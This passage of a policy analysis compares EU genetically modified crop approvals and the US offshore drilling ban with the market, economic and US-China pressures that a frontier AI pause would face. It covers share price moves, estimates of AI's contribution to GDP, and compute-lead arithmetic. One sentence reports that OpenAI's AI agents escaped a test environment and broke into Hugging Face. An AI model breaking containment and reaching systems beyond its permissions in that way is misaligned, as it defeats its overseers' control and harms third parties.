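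EU governments have not become more willing to vote for approvals of genetically modified crops. In 2015 the Commission acknowledged that it had taken every decision under the 2003 rules without the support of a qualified majority, and that a procedure meant for exceptional cases had become the norm. In 2017 it proposed to ignore abstentions in the final vote and to publish how each country had voted, which would have made it harder for ministers to leave unpopular approvals to the Commission. The governments and the European Parliament never adopted the change.

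EU farmers planted little GM maize after the moratorium ended. The kind they grow, MON810, resists the corn borer, a caterpillar that tunnels into the stalk. In 2013 they planted about 148,000 hectares of it, more than nine tenths of that in Spain. By 2019 the area had fallen to about 112,000 hectares, all in Spain and Portugal, or roughly 1 percent of the EU's maize. Farmers worldwide grew about 190 million hectares of GM crops that year. Spain's large share makes sense because the corn borer is a serious pest in parts of the country, such as the Ebro valley. Where the insect does little damage, the more expensive seed isn't worth buying.

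The EU has approved only one other GM crop for planting since the freeze ended. In March 2010 the Commission approved Amflora, a potato that the German company BASF designed to produce starch for paper and glue. Farmers grew it on small areas for two seasons. BASF gave up on the European market in January 2012, blaming a lack of acceptance. In 2013 the EU's General Court annulled the approval because the Commission had not followed its own procedure.

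Another maize, called 1507, shows how differently the Commission handled planting. Its developer, Pioneer, applied in 2001 for permission to sell seed, eventually sued the Commission for failing to act, and won in September 2013. The Commission then had to send a proposal to the ministers, and in February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed it, five supported it and four abstained. The 19 were not a qualified majority, so the decision fell to the Commission. It had approved Bt11 sweet maize in the same situation ten years earlier, but it did not approve 1507.

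The legal default was therefore the same for planting as for imports, but the Commission used it only for imports. Monsanto, the maker of MON810, gave up waiting in July 2013 and announced that it would withdraw its pending applications to grow new GM crops in the EU.

### Why livestock farmers needed the approvals

According to the European Commission, the EU needed more than 36 million tonnes of soya a year to feed its livestock in the early 2010s and grew 1.4 million. It imported nearly all of the rest from Brazil, Argentina, the United States and Paraguay, where about nine tenths of soya fields were planted with GM varieties.

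Most of that soya was of varieties that the EU had approved. The trouble came from new ones, because exporting countries usually approved them sooner than the EU did. Once a new variety was in the fields, a trace of it could stop a whole shipment:

1. Farmers sold the new variety into the same grain stores, trucks and ships that carried everything else, and some dust stayed behind after each load.
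2. European inspectors could detect minute amounts of it.
3. EU law allowed no trace of an unapproved GMO, so a few grains or a little dust made the entire cargo illegal.
4. The importer had to pay for sending the ship elsewhere, and other importers stopped buying from that country until the risk had passed.

In 2009, European ports turned away nearly 200,000 tonnes of otherwise legal American soya because tests had found traces of two GM maize varieties, MON88017 and MIR604. The Commission approved MON88017 in October and MIR604 in November, after ministers had again failed to reach a qualified majority.

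In 2011 the EU also set a tolerance of 0.1 percent for traces of unapproved GM varieties in feed, roughly the lowest level at which different laboratories get consistent results. The tolerance applies only if the variety is legal in an exporting country and its developer has an application pending in the EU, or if an earlier EU approval has expired. The limit for food imports stayed at zero. Feed companies had lobbied for a higher limit because a mixed cargo can still exceed 0.1 percent.

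The EU's labelling rules cover GM feed but not the meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate it. European farms could therefore use the approved crops as feed for years without many products labelled as GM reaching supermarkets, which gave shoppers little occasion to object.

### The right to opt out

National bans on planting had a weak legal basis until 2015. In 2011, for example, France's highest administrative court struck down the French ban on MON810 maize, after a ruling from the European Court of Justice. The government banned the maize again in 2012, and the court annulled that ban in 2013. In 2014 France imposed a third ban and then passed a law against all GM maize. Each time the government had to argue that the maize was dangerous, and it lacked the evidence.

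Directive 2015/412 removed the need for that argument. While an application is pending, a government can ask the company to leave its territory out of the approval. If the company refuses, or if the crop already has approval, the government can restrict planting for reasons such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects. Those reasons may not conflict with the EU's assessment of environmental risk. By the deadline in October 2015, 17 countries and four regions (Wallonia, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland) had asked to exclude all or part of their territory from existing or pending approvals. Monsanto did not contest the requests about MON810.

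Supporters of the directive hoped that governments that could keep GM crops out of their own fields would stop blocking them for other countries. But the EU has approved no new GM crop for planting since, perhaps because companies thought the remaining market was too small to justify the cost of applying.

In April 2015 the Commission proposed the same freedom for imports, which would have let a country forbid the use of GM food and feed that the EU had approved. The European Parliament rejected the proposal in October by 577 votes to 75. Members from both sides thought it unworkable, because food and feed cross the EU's internal borders without checks, and many feared for the supply of protein to livestock farms. The United States had also criticised the proposal.

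The latest dispute is over new genomic techniques, such as CRISPR gene editing, which change a plant's DNA at a chosen spot, often without adding a gene from another species. In July 2018 the European Court of Justice held that plants made this way count as GMOs. The Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, and negotiators for the Council and the Parliament reached a provisional deal in December 2025.

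Under the deal, plants with a limited number of genetic changes that conventional breeding could also have produced would be exempt from most of the GMO rules, and only their seed would need a label. Other gene-edited plants would remain GMOs, and countries could still ban farmers from growing them. Plants that tolerate herbicides or make an insecticide cannot qualify for the exemption, and nearly all GM crops now grown worldwide have at least one of these traits. The law would first apply two years after it enters into force, so the old rules will cover gene-edited plants until at least 2028.

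### Where restriction returned

On the US coasts and in European fields, restrictions returned in other forms soon after the original ones ended. Departmental plans and presidential withdrawals replaced the rider, while national bans and then the opt-out blocked much of what the European freeze had blocked. People living near the drilling or planting expected to bear its risks, such as oil on a tourist beach or GM pollen in a neighbour's organic maize. The gain was usually modest, because oil companies had better prospects elsewhere and most European farmers had little use for the one GM crop on offer.

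Opposition alone does not explain these outcomes, because GM feed imports were approved despite it. Many of the governments that refused GM crops for their own fields also voted against the imports for twenty years. The difference seems to be that refusing the imports would have hurt existing businesses. Farmers and feed mills would have lost money within weeks without imported soya, whereas nobody in Virginia lost an existing oil job when Salazar cancelled the sale there.

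Trade pressure is a competing explanation, because the countries that won the WTO case wanted to sell grain to Europe and cared much less about what Europeans planted. But the approvals of late 2009 came directly after a threat to feed supplies.

The eastern Gulf is harder to reconcile with the idea that restrictions return only where the gain is small. Oil companies have wanted the area for decades, and it lies next to the pipelines and ports of the country's most productive offshore region. But a president who favoured drilling extended its closure for ten years, during an election season, because politicians from his own party wanted him to. Florida's hotels and fishing boats were already earning money there, while oil companies did not yet know how much oil the area held.

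## How markets, growth and users would press on a frontier AI pause

In 2008 economic pressure worked against the drilling ban through voters. Fuel prices had risen, many voters believed drilling would lower them, and politicians facing an election changed their positions. No government has paused frontier AI development, so there is no direct evidence of how the same pressure would affect a pause. But in September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development, and the next day's trading gave some idea of who would bear the cost of a slowdown first.

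### What investors did on 14 September 2026

Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing on Saturday 12 September. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said they agreed. On Monday, the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell by as much as 1.3 percent but closed only 0.6 percent down (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*). More companies in the broader S&P 500 index rose than fell.

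Some AI companies did much worse than the index, and others gained. The closing figures in the table come from Choe and from *综述丨人工智能股大跌拖累美国股指走低* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese-language market report. The morning figures for the cloud companies come from *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026).

| Group | Change in share price |
|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Nvidia −3.4%, Micron −5.3%, Intel −5.6% |
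| Companies that buy the chips for their data centres (morning) | Alphabet almost +2%, Microsoft +1.6%, Meta +1.4%, Amazon −1.6% |
| SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI | −10.7% |
| Software companies that AI might displace | Autodesk +7.8%, Intuit +5.5%, Adobe +5.3% |

The gains at Alphabet and Meta probably lasted until the close. The communication services sector, which includes both, ended the day up 2.79 percent, while the technology sector fell 1.67 percent (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026)).

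A slowdown would affect Nvidia and the cloud companies differently because the cloud companies' spending is Nvidia's revenue. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if AI progress slowed, the cloud companies would "all stop building data centers and just digest what they have". They would still earn money from the data centres already built, and their cash flow would rise because they were spending less. Amazon went through something similar when it cut back on new warehouses after the pandemic. Nvidia, however, would lose orders. David Wagner, an investor at Aptus Capital Advisors, was less sure that the cloud companies would do well, and told Liu that slower spending might hurt company profits even as it improved cash flow.

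The oil companies of 2008 all wanted more access to the seabed. The AI industry might be less united against a pause, at least if it applied to every company at once. A cloud company that stops building alone risks losing customers to its rivals, while a rule that binds them all would let each one save money without that risk. Still, the cloud companies don't act as if they want such a rule. They currently plan to spend $500 billion more than in 2026, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026).

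AI developers might split too. The technology analyst Dan Ives pointed out that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up. The same could happen under a formal pause, because a ban on systems more capable than the best existing ones would not restrict a company until it reached that level. The leaders would lose part of their advantage and so have the most reason to want the pause lifted, although two of them were the ones calling for a slowdown.

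The price changes are a poor measure of what a pause would cost. Oil prices and interest rates were also rising that day, and SoftBank had a separate reason to fall, because Altman had said that OpenAI would probably not sell shares to the public until 2027. Nor had any company stopped training models. "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down," Luria said. Investors were presumably reacting to a change in the odds, roughly like this:

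price fall = rise in the probability of a slowdown × loss if it happens.

Even if all of Nvidia's 3.4 percent fall came from the calls for a slowdown, the fall alone doesn't show how much investors expected a real slowdown to cut Nvidia's value. If the weekend's news made a real slowdown 20 percentage points more likely, they expected a loss of 17 percent. If the news added only 5 points, they expected a loss of 68 percent.

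Lifting a pause would also help investors much faster than lifting the drilling ban could have helped drivers. New leases would have produced no oil for years, but share prices depend on expectations, so Nvidia's shares could recover within hours of an announcement that a pause was over. Shareholders calling for an end to the pause would therefore have good reason to believe it would help them.

President Trump opposed restraint anyway. He said he worried about losing the country's lead over China, and wrote on the Monday that the only guardrail AI needs "is a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Under a president with these views, market pressure would be more likely to prevent a pause than to end one.

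### How much US growth depends on AI investment

If the whole economy depended on AI investment, a pause could put people out of work, and the pressure to end it would spread well beyond shareholders. Some estimates suggest the economy is this dependent. *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, from Apollo, a large investment company, attributes about two thirds of recent growth to AI. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) puts the share at one third. Fortune (2025) reported the Harvard economist Jason Furman's calculation that growth in the first half of 2025 would have been close to zero without technology investment.

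Other estimates are much smaller, including those in Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026), Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows*, and Furman's own later study, *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). Furman's study used FRB/US, the model of the US economy that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting.

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
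| Apollo | AI investment, including software, over three quarters | 1.3 points of about 2 points of growth |
| PYMNTS | AI-related developments, as of August 2026 | About a third of growth |
| Fortune | Growth in early 2025 without data centres and information technology | 0.1% at an annual rate |
| Oxford Economics | AI spending in 2025 | Added 0.4 points |
| Morningstar | AI investment in 2025 | Added 0.4 points |
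| Furman | Data centre buildout alone, by the third quarter of 2026 | GDP 0.3% higher |
| Furman | Buildout and the rise in share prices together | GDP 0.6% higher |

Imports account for much of the gap. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, and statisticians calculate it from spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports.

When an American company buys $100 worth of servers made in Taiwan, investment and imports each rise by $100 and cancel out, so GDP does not change. An estimate that counts only the investment overstates growth by $100.

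Furman puts spending on data centres and their equipment at 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, and assumes that 75 percent of the extra is imported. The share is close to 90 percent for computers but only about 10 percent for construction. That leaves

1.3% × (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.3%

of GDP as extra American production. The full simulation gives nearly the same answer, although it also allows for effects on other spending and on interest rates. Furman thinks the true import share could be higher, which would make the effect smaller still.

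Apollo's 65 percent appears not to subtract imports. It also includes software, which Furman's simulation leaves out. American companies write much of that software themselves, so imports are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Apollo's share is also large partly because growth was slow. The same 1.3 points would have been about a third of the total if the economy had grown by 4 percent instead of 2.

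Subtracting technology from growth, as Furman did in 2025, has another weakness. It assumes that the money and workers would otherwise have been idle, but the Federal Reserve already considered the economy at full employment when the AI boom added to demand. The Fed responds to extra demand with higher interest rates, which hold back housing and other investment. Private investment outside data centres and their equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Some of the lost investment would probably have gone ahead without the boom.

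Economists still disagree about how much AI investment contributes to growth. Economists at Goldman Sachs argued that imports entirely cancelled out its contribution in 2025. Morningstar thinks this estimate is too low, and that the contribution would have been 0.6 percentage points if the official statistics had measured it properly. Both estimates are far below the half or more of growth that the larger estimates imply.

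### What an investment slump would cost

The Fed's model is roughly symmetric, so Furman could also use it to estimate what would happen if the buildout stopped and the gains in AI shares disappeared. Growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. Furman calls this "nothing resembling a recession", though he stresses that the estimate comes from just one model.

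About half of the 0.6 percent in his simulation comes from share prices. Seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. People who own shares spend more when they feel richer, and cut back when prices fall. Menzie Chinn, an economist, cites an estimate in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) that each dollar of wealth in shares adds about 2.7 cents to consumption. One of his illustrations is a $3 trillion fall in the stock market, which at that rate would reduce spending by

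$3 trillion × 0.027 = $81 billion,

or about 0.24 percent of GDP. Taking a full 1 percent off GDP in this way would require a fall of more than $12 trillion. Chinn therefore doubts that the effect on consumption would be enough to make the economy shrink, but warns that a disorderly fall would also create uncertainty, which reduces spending further.

Capital Economics, a research company, reached a similar conclusion in November. It estimated that a retreat from AI investment would take about 0.3 percentage points off US growth, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Data centres take years to build, so work already under way would continue for some time, and few American technology jobs depend on the boom. Taiwan and South Korea, which supply the equipment, would suffer more.

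International bodies have modelled worse outcomes. *AI拉升全球经济，脆弱临界点又在哪？* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports an International Monetary Fund scenario in which AI disappoints investors, technology spending drops, asset prices fall sharply, and the world loses about 1.2 percent of its output over two years. In another scenario, from a research office that monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia, growth in AI investment slows to its 2024 pace and the region's economic growth drops to 2.5 percent in 2027, from a forecast 4.1 percent in 2026.

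Most of the macroeconomists in the FT-Booth survey of late November expected the next US recession to start in 2029 or later. They most often chose a collapse in AI spending as its probable cause.

These results all concern a slump in AI investment or share prices rather than a pause in training frontier models. During a pause, companies could still build data centres and sell their existing models. A pause would lead to a slump only to the extent that companies were building for future training runs or counting on revenue from models they could no longer develop. Suppose a pause cancelled a third of the buildout and wiped out a third of the gains in share prices. If the effects in Furman's simulation shrink in proportion, GDP would end up about 0.2 percent lower.

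The expected length of the pause probably matters more than the training. Investors who expected it to last six months would have little reason to abandon a data centre that takes years to build and then runs for many more. If they thought the pause might never end, the effect could approach that of a full collapse.

Capital Economics expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and to fall in 2028, even without a pause. If a pause were in force by then, its opponents would blame it for the fall, and it would be hard to prove them wrong.

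### Debt and shareholders

An average effect on GDP can hide serious trouble for particular companies, especially those that have borrowed. The big technology companies could once pay for data centres from their own profits. According to Columbia Business School, the industry now relies increasingly on outside investors, private credit firms (lenders that are not banks) and complicated financing arrangements, which spread the risk through the financial system. Nvidia accounts for about $700 billion in corporate commitments, according to figures that Chinn quotes from Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, who discussed them as part of "circular financing", in which a supplier funds the customers who buy its products.

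A pause would be expensive for companies that borrowed to build data centres for the next generation of models, because they would owe interest every month even if those models arrived two years late. They could rent the buildings out to run existing models, though perhaps for less than planned. If enough borrowers missed payments, lenders would lose money too, and the government would face demands to end the pause to protect financial stability. Something similar but milder happened in 2008, when the financial crisis probably hastened the Democrats' decision to drop the offshore drilling ban.

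That would be much stronger pressure than a 0.6 percent fall in the Nasdaq. It would also reach officials quickly and directly, without waiting for an election. But a government that wanted to keep the pause could lend to the struggling companies, which might be less damaging than abandoning a policy it believed in.

Shareholders in a listed AI company have limited legal power over a pause. American courts seldom overrule directors who made an informed decision in good faith, and they are even less likely to overrule directors who stop training because the law requires it. Shareholders have a better case if the company misled them, for example by promising a new model while privately planning to stop work on it.

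Shareholders, though, mostly put pressure on a company by selling their shares. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the value of the shares that employees receive as pay. In September Anthropic was reportedly on course to list on the Nasdaq that autumn, while OpenAI had put off its listing to 2027. A listed company would find a voluntary pause harder to sustain, because its share price would reflect every month of the pause. A private company also has investors to satisfy, but it faces them less often and can explain itself to them confidentially.

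### What users would lose

Under a pause, people would keep the AI models they already use and go without better ones they have never used. By August 2025, 55 percent of people in the United States were using generative AI, and 37 percent of workers were, according to *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026). A government that switched off the existing models would anger many of these people at once, but few of them could say what they had missed because of a pause on better models.

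This makes a pause look more like the ban on drilling off Virginia, where drilling had not begun, than like restrictions on the GM feed that European farms already depended on.

A shortage of computing power could make the loss more noticeable. Companies use much the same kinds of chips to train new models and to run existing ones for customers, so a pause would free some chips to serve users, and the service might at first become faster or cheaper. But demand has been growing quickly. Gao quotes Christian Nolting, the chief investment officer of Deutsche Bank's private bank, as saying that global use of tokens, the small chunks of text that AI models process, rose nearly twentyfold in a year.

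Suppose that training takes up half of all AI computing power and that a pause hands all of it over to users. The capacity for serving them would double. At twentyfold growth a year, demand doubles in

12 months × ln 2 ÷ ln 20 ≈ 2.8 months,

so the relief would be gone in less than three months unless companies kept adding chips or made the models cheaper to run. Growth that fast is unlikely to last, and some of it comes from falling prices. Still, the effect on users depends a good deal on whether a pause stops only training or stops the construction of data centres too. If construction stopped, companies would have to raise prices or ration access to the existing models, and users would lose something they already had.

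A pause would also hurt companies that have planned on better models. A software company may have promised its customers a product that only works if the next model makes fewer mistakes, or an employer may have held off hiring because it expected AI to do the work. These companies could say exactly how much a pause was costing them and could afford lobbyists.

A pause might not disappoint many companies yet. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Federal Reserve staff, found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. These firms could keep improving their work for years with existing models. But the study, most of whose analysis dates from June 2026, also found that adoption was growing rapidly, so the later a pause begins, the more companies it will disappoint.

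### A pause compared with a $4 gallon

On the day AI shares fell, American drivers were again paying more than $4 for gasoline. The war with Iran had raised the average price to nearly $4.32 a gallon, from $3.18 a year earlier, according to Choe. The United States burns very roughly 1,000 gallons a year per household, so an increase of $1.14 a gallon comes to about $1,100 a year for each.

A complete collapse of the AI boom might cost about as much on paper. Furman's figures imply a GDP of around $34 trillion. Half a percent of that is $170 billion, or nearly $1,300 for each of roughly 134 million US households. A pause that caused a third of that loss would cost each household a little over $400. These are crude averages, and lost output is not quite the same as a higher fuel bill, but they suggest that the two shocks do not differ enormously in size.

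They would feel very different, however. Drivers see the price of gasoline on a sign every day, pay it every week, and know what it was last year. Nobody would get a bill for a pause. Much of the loss would fall on people with large shareholdings, and the rest would be pay rises and jobs that never came. Some households might even gain, because weaker demand would give the Federal Reserve a reason to lower interest rates.

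A pause would not face the main pressure that the drilling ban faced, unless it set off a financial crisis or made existing AI services noticeably worse. Its strongest opponents would be chipmakers, lenders, shareholders and the companies that had planned on better models. They would be more likely to lobby officials directly than to wait for public anger. In this respect, the pressure would be closer to what the European Commission faced from companies with pending applications.

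### Public opinion, electricity and data centres

In 2026 most Americans told pollsters that AI was moving too fast, so a politician who voted for a pause would start out with public opinion on their side. By contrast, a clear majority wanted to lift the offshore drilling ban in its last summer.

That support might be shallow. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may only want safety tests or better protection for children, and gives up nothing by saying so. Public opinion on energy also favoured restraint in early 2008, until the price of gasoline rose by about a dollar a gallon. But a pause would not obviously produce a similar shock.

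For now, the visible costs of AI come from expansion. Data centres use a great deal of electricity, and if demand grows faster than supply, other customers may pay more. Construction can also compete with other local needs. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted the economist Neil Dutta, who worried that building data centres could reduce homebuilding. Carollo and colleagues found that prices had risen for some data centre components, such as memory chips, which are also used in phones and laptops.

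Electricity bills could create political pressure as gasoline prices did in 2008, but in favour of restriction. They arrive every month, residents can see the large new data centre nearby that they blame, and local politicians can offer to stop the next one. The issue has already reached state politics. In November 2026 EconoTimes reported that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, was seeking a pause on building new data centres.

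A data centre moratorium differs from a frontier AI pause because it only prevents construction in one place. A company can still build elsewhere or train its next model in the data centres it already has. If many states adopted a moratorium, computing power would grow more slowly, and frontier AI would probably advance more slowly too. Capital Economics lists restrictions on data centre development among the risks to AI investment. But such moratoria would hold back the running of existing models as much as the training of new ones.

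A pause on training might do little to lower electricity bills. As long as demand for existing models keeps growing, companies will use the freed chips to serve customers, and the data centres will draw about as much power as before. People who supported a pause in the hope of cheaper electricity could then lose interest in it.

Advocates of a frontier pause might still welcome local opponents of data centres as allies. But the alliance could produce a ban on construction, the kind of restriction most likely to turn users against it. With demand for AI rising and no new data centres to meet it, existing models would cost more to use. Users would notice the higher prices, and the obvious remedy would be to let companies build again.

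## How foreign rivals and trade partners would press on a frontier AI pause

Foreign governments could undermine a pause in two ways. A rival can do it simply by continuing its own development, because the pausing country's leaders would fear being overtaken. A trade partner has to act, for example by complaining that the pause reduces its companies' sales and threatening tariffs. Trade partners pressed the EU to end its freeze on GMO approvals, but no European government feared that a rival would gain power over it by planting GM maize first.

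### How Washington and Beijing answered the calls to slow down

President Trump responded the day after Amodei published his September essay, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but attributed the warnings to unnamed "negative forces".

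Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, rejected a moratorium the same day because "China will overlap us". He said Congress would lose the race if it rushed to regulate, and that he wanted the companies to lead in making AI safer (Duster (2026), in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged that significant safety legislation was unlikely before a major incident.

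A few days before the calls for a slowdown, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter" and there would be "no day after tomorrow" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026)). On 15 September he told Congress that Chinese companies were distilling American models, which means training their own models on the answers of stronger ones. He wanted more American open-source models to compete with China (Revell, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (2026)).

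These statements leave out how a Chinese lead would cause harm. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, how long the lead would last, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. The answers affect how long a pause could safely last, because a country can tolerate being a few months behind in a commercial product for years, but perhaps not in a weapon.

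In China, the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party's People's Daily, presented the American disagreement over slowing AI as a sham. Experts it quoted said that both the companies that wanted to slow down and the officials who refused aimed to contain China. "No company will actually slow down," said Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running" (Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). The Foreign Ministry's spokesman was milder, warning against fear-mongering and confrontation and calling for joint development of AI.

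The suspicion has some basis, because in the same essay Amodei asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China and promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. But it does not explain the timing. During the summer, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Amodei gave that incident as one of his two main reasons.

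The Global Times also cited Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the best Chinese model only 2.7 percent behind the best American one. The figure comes from a website where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Wang Zhiyuan, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the talks between the two governments, gives the scores as 1,503 for the American model and 1,464 for the Chinese one. The percentage means little because the zero point of such a scale is arbitrary, but a 39-point difference implies that people would prefer the American model's answer about 55 percent of the time. Preferences in short conversations are still a poor guide to which country is ahead in using AI to do research.

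### Three positions on slowing down while China continues

Amodei's September plan is to slow AI development without stopping it. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei thinks even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

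Amodei rejects a pause for three reasons, which he gave in November: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he wrote, it would stop. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates. Anthropic has argued that democracies are most likely to engage China successfully on safety if they have defended their advantage in computing power.

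Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, gives another reason to prefer pacing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Many people in the industry believe that someone will eventually build any possible technology, so they consider an indefinite pause impractical. This argument is weaker against a pause with a fixed end.

The AI Futures Project thinks that Amodei's plan buys too little time. Lifland argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is far shorter. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies may use a much stronger new model to help build its successors. In the project's model, this wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months.

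Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause before negotiating with China, partly to show that it is serious. Under this plan, if the talks failed and development resumed, the United States would try to slow China down. A real halt would be good evidence against Ma's claim that no American company will ever stop. But China might use the pause to catch up, and the plan depends on American officials being able to recognize that before the lead is gone.

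The research organisation Forethought comes closer to Amodei's conclusion, but with a different argument. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), companies would slow their own progress, for example by capping the computing power they devote to research, while people went on using AI freely. Parrack argues that the United States can accept this slowdown because its main advantage is its computing power, about nine times China's, rather than its models' lead of a few months.

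Parrack supports this with four claims:

- **Speed.** Pacing may cost little progress overall, because safety failures have already cost OpenAI weeks or months in failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.
- **Security.** A lead is worth little if a rival can steal the models, so the United States needs time to protect its laboratories.
- **Research.** A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast.
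- **Use.** Even with equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, including for defence.

### How much time the American advantage could buy

Other estimates of the computing advantage are close to Parrack's. Dan Wang puts it at about seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten to one. Wang also estimates that American models are six to nine months ahead.

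Parrack's research figures fit a square-root rule, in which four times the computing power makes research twice as fast:

relative speed = √(relative computing power) = √3.5 ≈ 1.9.

This rule and Wang's estimate of the lead allow a rough calculation of how long the United States could spend on safety without China getting ahead. Suppose American companies working at full speed are 12 months from a dangerous level of capability.

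1. China needs 6 to 9 months to reach the present American level.
2. From there it needs 12 × 1.9 ≈ 23 months to reach the dangerous level.
3. It therefore arrives after 29 to 32 months, which is 17 to 20 months later than the United States would at full speed.

The United States could pause for those 17 to 20 months without falling behind China. That is about the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes for, but much less than the many years Lifland thinks are necessary. So the two disagree more about how long safety research will take than about China.

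Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail: China might pool its computing power when the United States could not, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. Pooling is a serious problem for the research claim. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory, and that it probably has enough to match leading American training runs. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly attributes China's competitive models to its ability to put enough resources into individual priorities.

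The next table shows how much faster the leading American company's research would be than that of a single competing Chinese project. The figures come from the square-root rule and the assumption that the United States has nine times China's total computing power.

| American company's share of US computing power | Chinese project uses half of China's | Chinese project uses all of China's |
|---|---|---|
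| 10% | 1.3 times as fast | 0.95 times |
| 20% | 1.9 times | 1.3 times |
| 30% | 2.3 times | 1.6 times |

Parrack's speed advantage of 1.9 would therefore hold if the leading American company had a fifth of the country's computing power and China already put half of its own into one project. If China put everything into that project, the speed advantage would fall to 1.3 and the spare time to between 10 and 13 months. China probably wouldn't go that far, because it would have to switch off the AI services its own people and companies use. American companies could also pool their chips, but they are competitors, and competition law might forbid it unless the government helped.

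The claim about AI workers survives pooling better. Parrack calculates that if China spent half of its computing power on research and an American company matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for other uses:

(9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 17.

This calculation includes only one American company. If four companies each matched the Chinese effort, the ratio would be 14, or 10 using Wang's seven-to-one figure. The advantage is large in every case.

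Export controls are less dependable. The United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips again just before Trump met Xi Jinping in November, but Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes American policy as still undecided between strictly enforcing the controls and trading them away in a deal with China. Chipmakers have a strong interest in such a deal. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) compares the Chinese market's hold on Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, to that of Tolkien's One Ring.

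If a pause led American companies to order fewer chips, Nvidia would have more reason to lobby for sales to China, and those sales would reduce the advantage that was supposed to make slowing down safe. But CSIS and RAND both expect export controls on chips to matter more if training runs keep growing, because a frontier model might eventually need millions of chips. That favours slowing down later rather than now, at least as far as China is concerned.

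If China could steal American models overnight, the United States would have almost no lead to use up during a pause. But if Chinese companies depend on distilling American models, they should also slow down when the Americans do, and the lead would last longer than calculated. It is unclear which effect is bigger.

Parrack's argument for pacing applies poorly to a full pause. On the assumptions above, the United States could in theory stop all frontier research for 17 to 20 months, restart at full speed and still reach the dangerous level at the same time as China. But Chinese models would pass American ones after six to nine months and stay ahead for nearly two years. Pacing would let the United States use the same amount of time without ever falling behind.

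If a Chinese model took the lead during a pause, it could create pressure to end the pause, as $4 gasoline did with the drilling ban. Voters and members of Congress would see the news, and ending the pause would be the obvious response. In January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that nearly matched American ones, Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. He had not asked anyone to stop developing AI, but a president who had would be blamed for the Chinese lead.

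### What the United States and China have agreed

Neither government has agreed to limit the training of AI models. Their agreements in the autumn of 2026 concern communication and military decisions.

On 16 September, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the United States was open to discussing shared AI risks. Four days later, in New York, Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents. Beijing did not say at first whether it accepted the proposal, and the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

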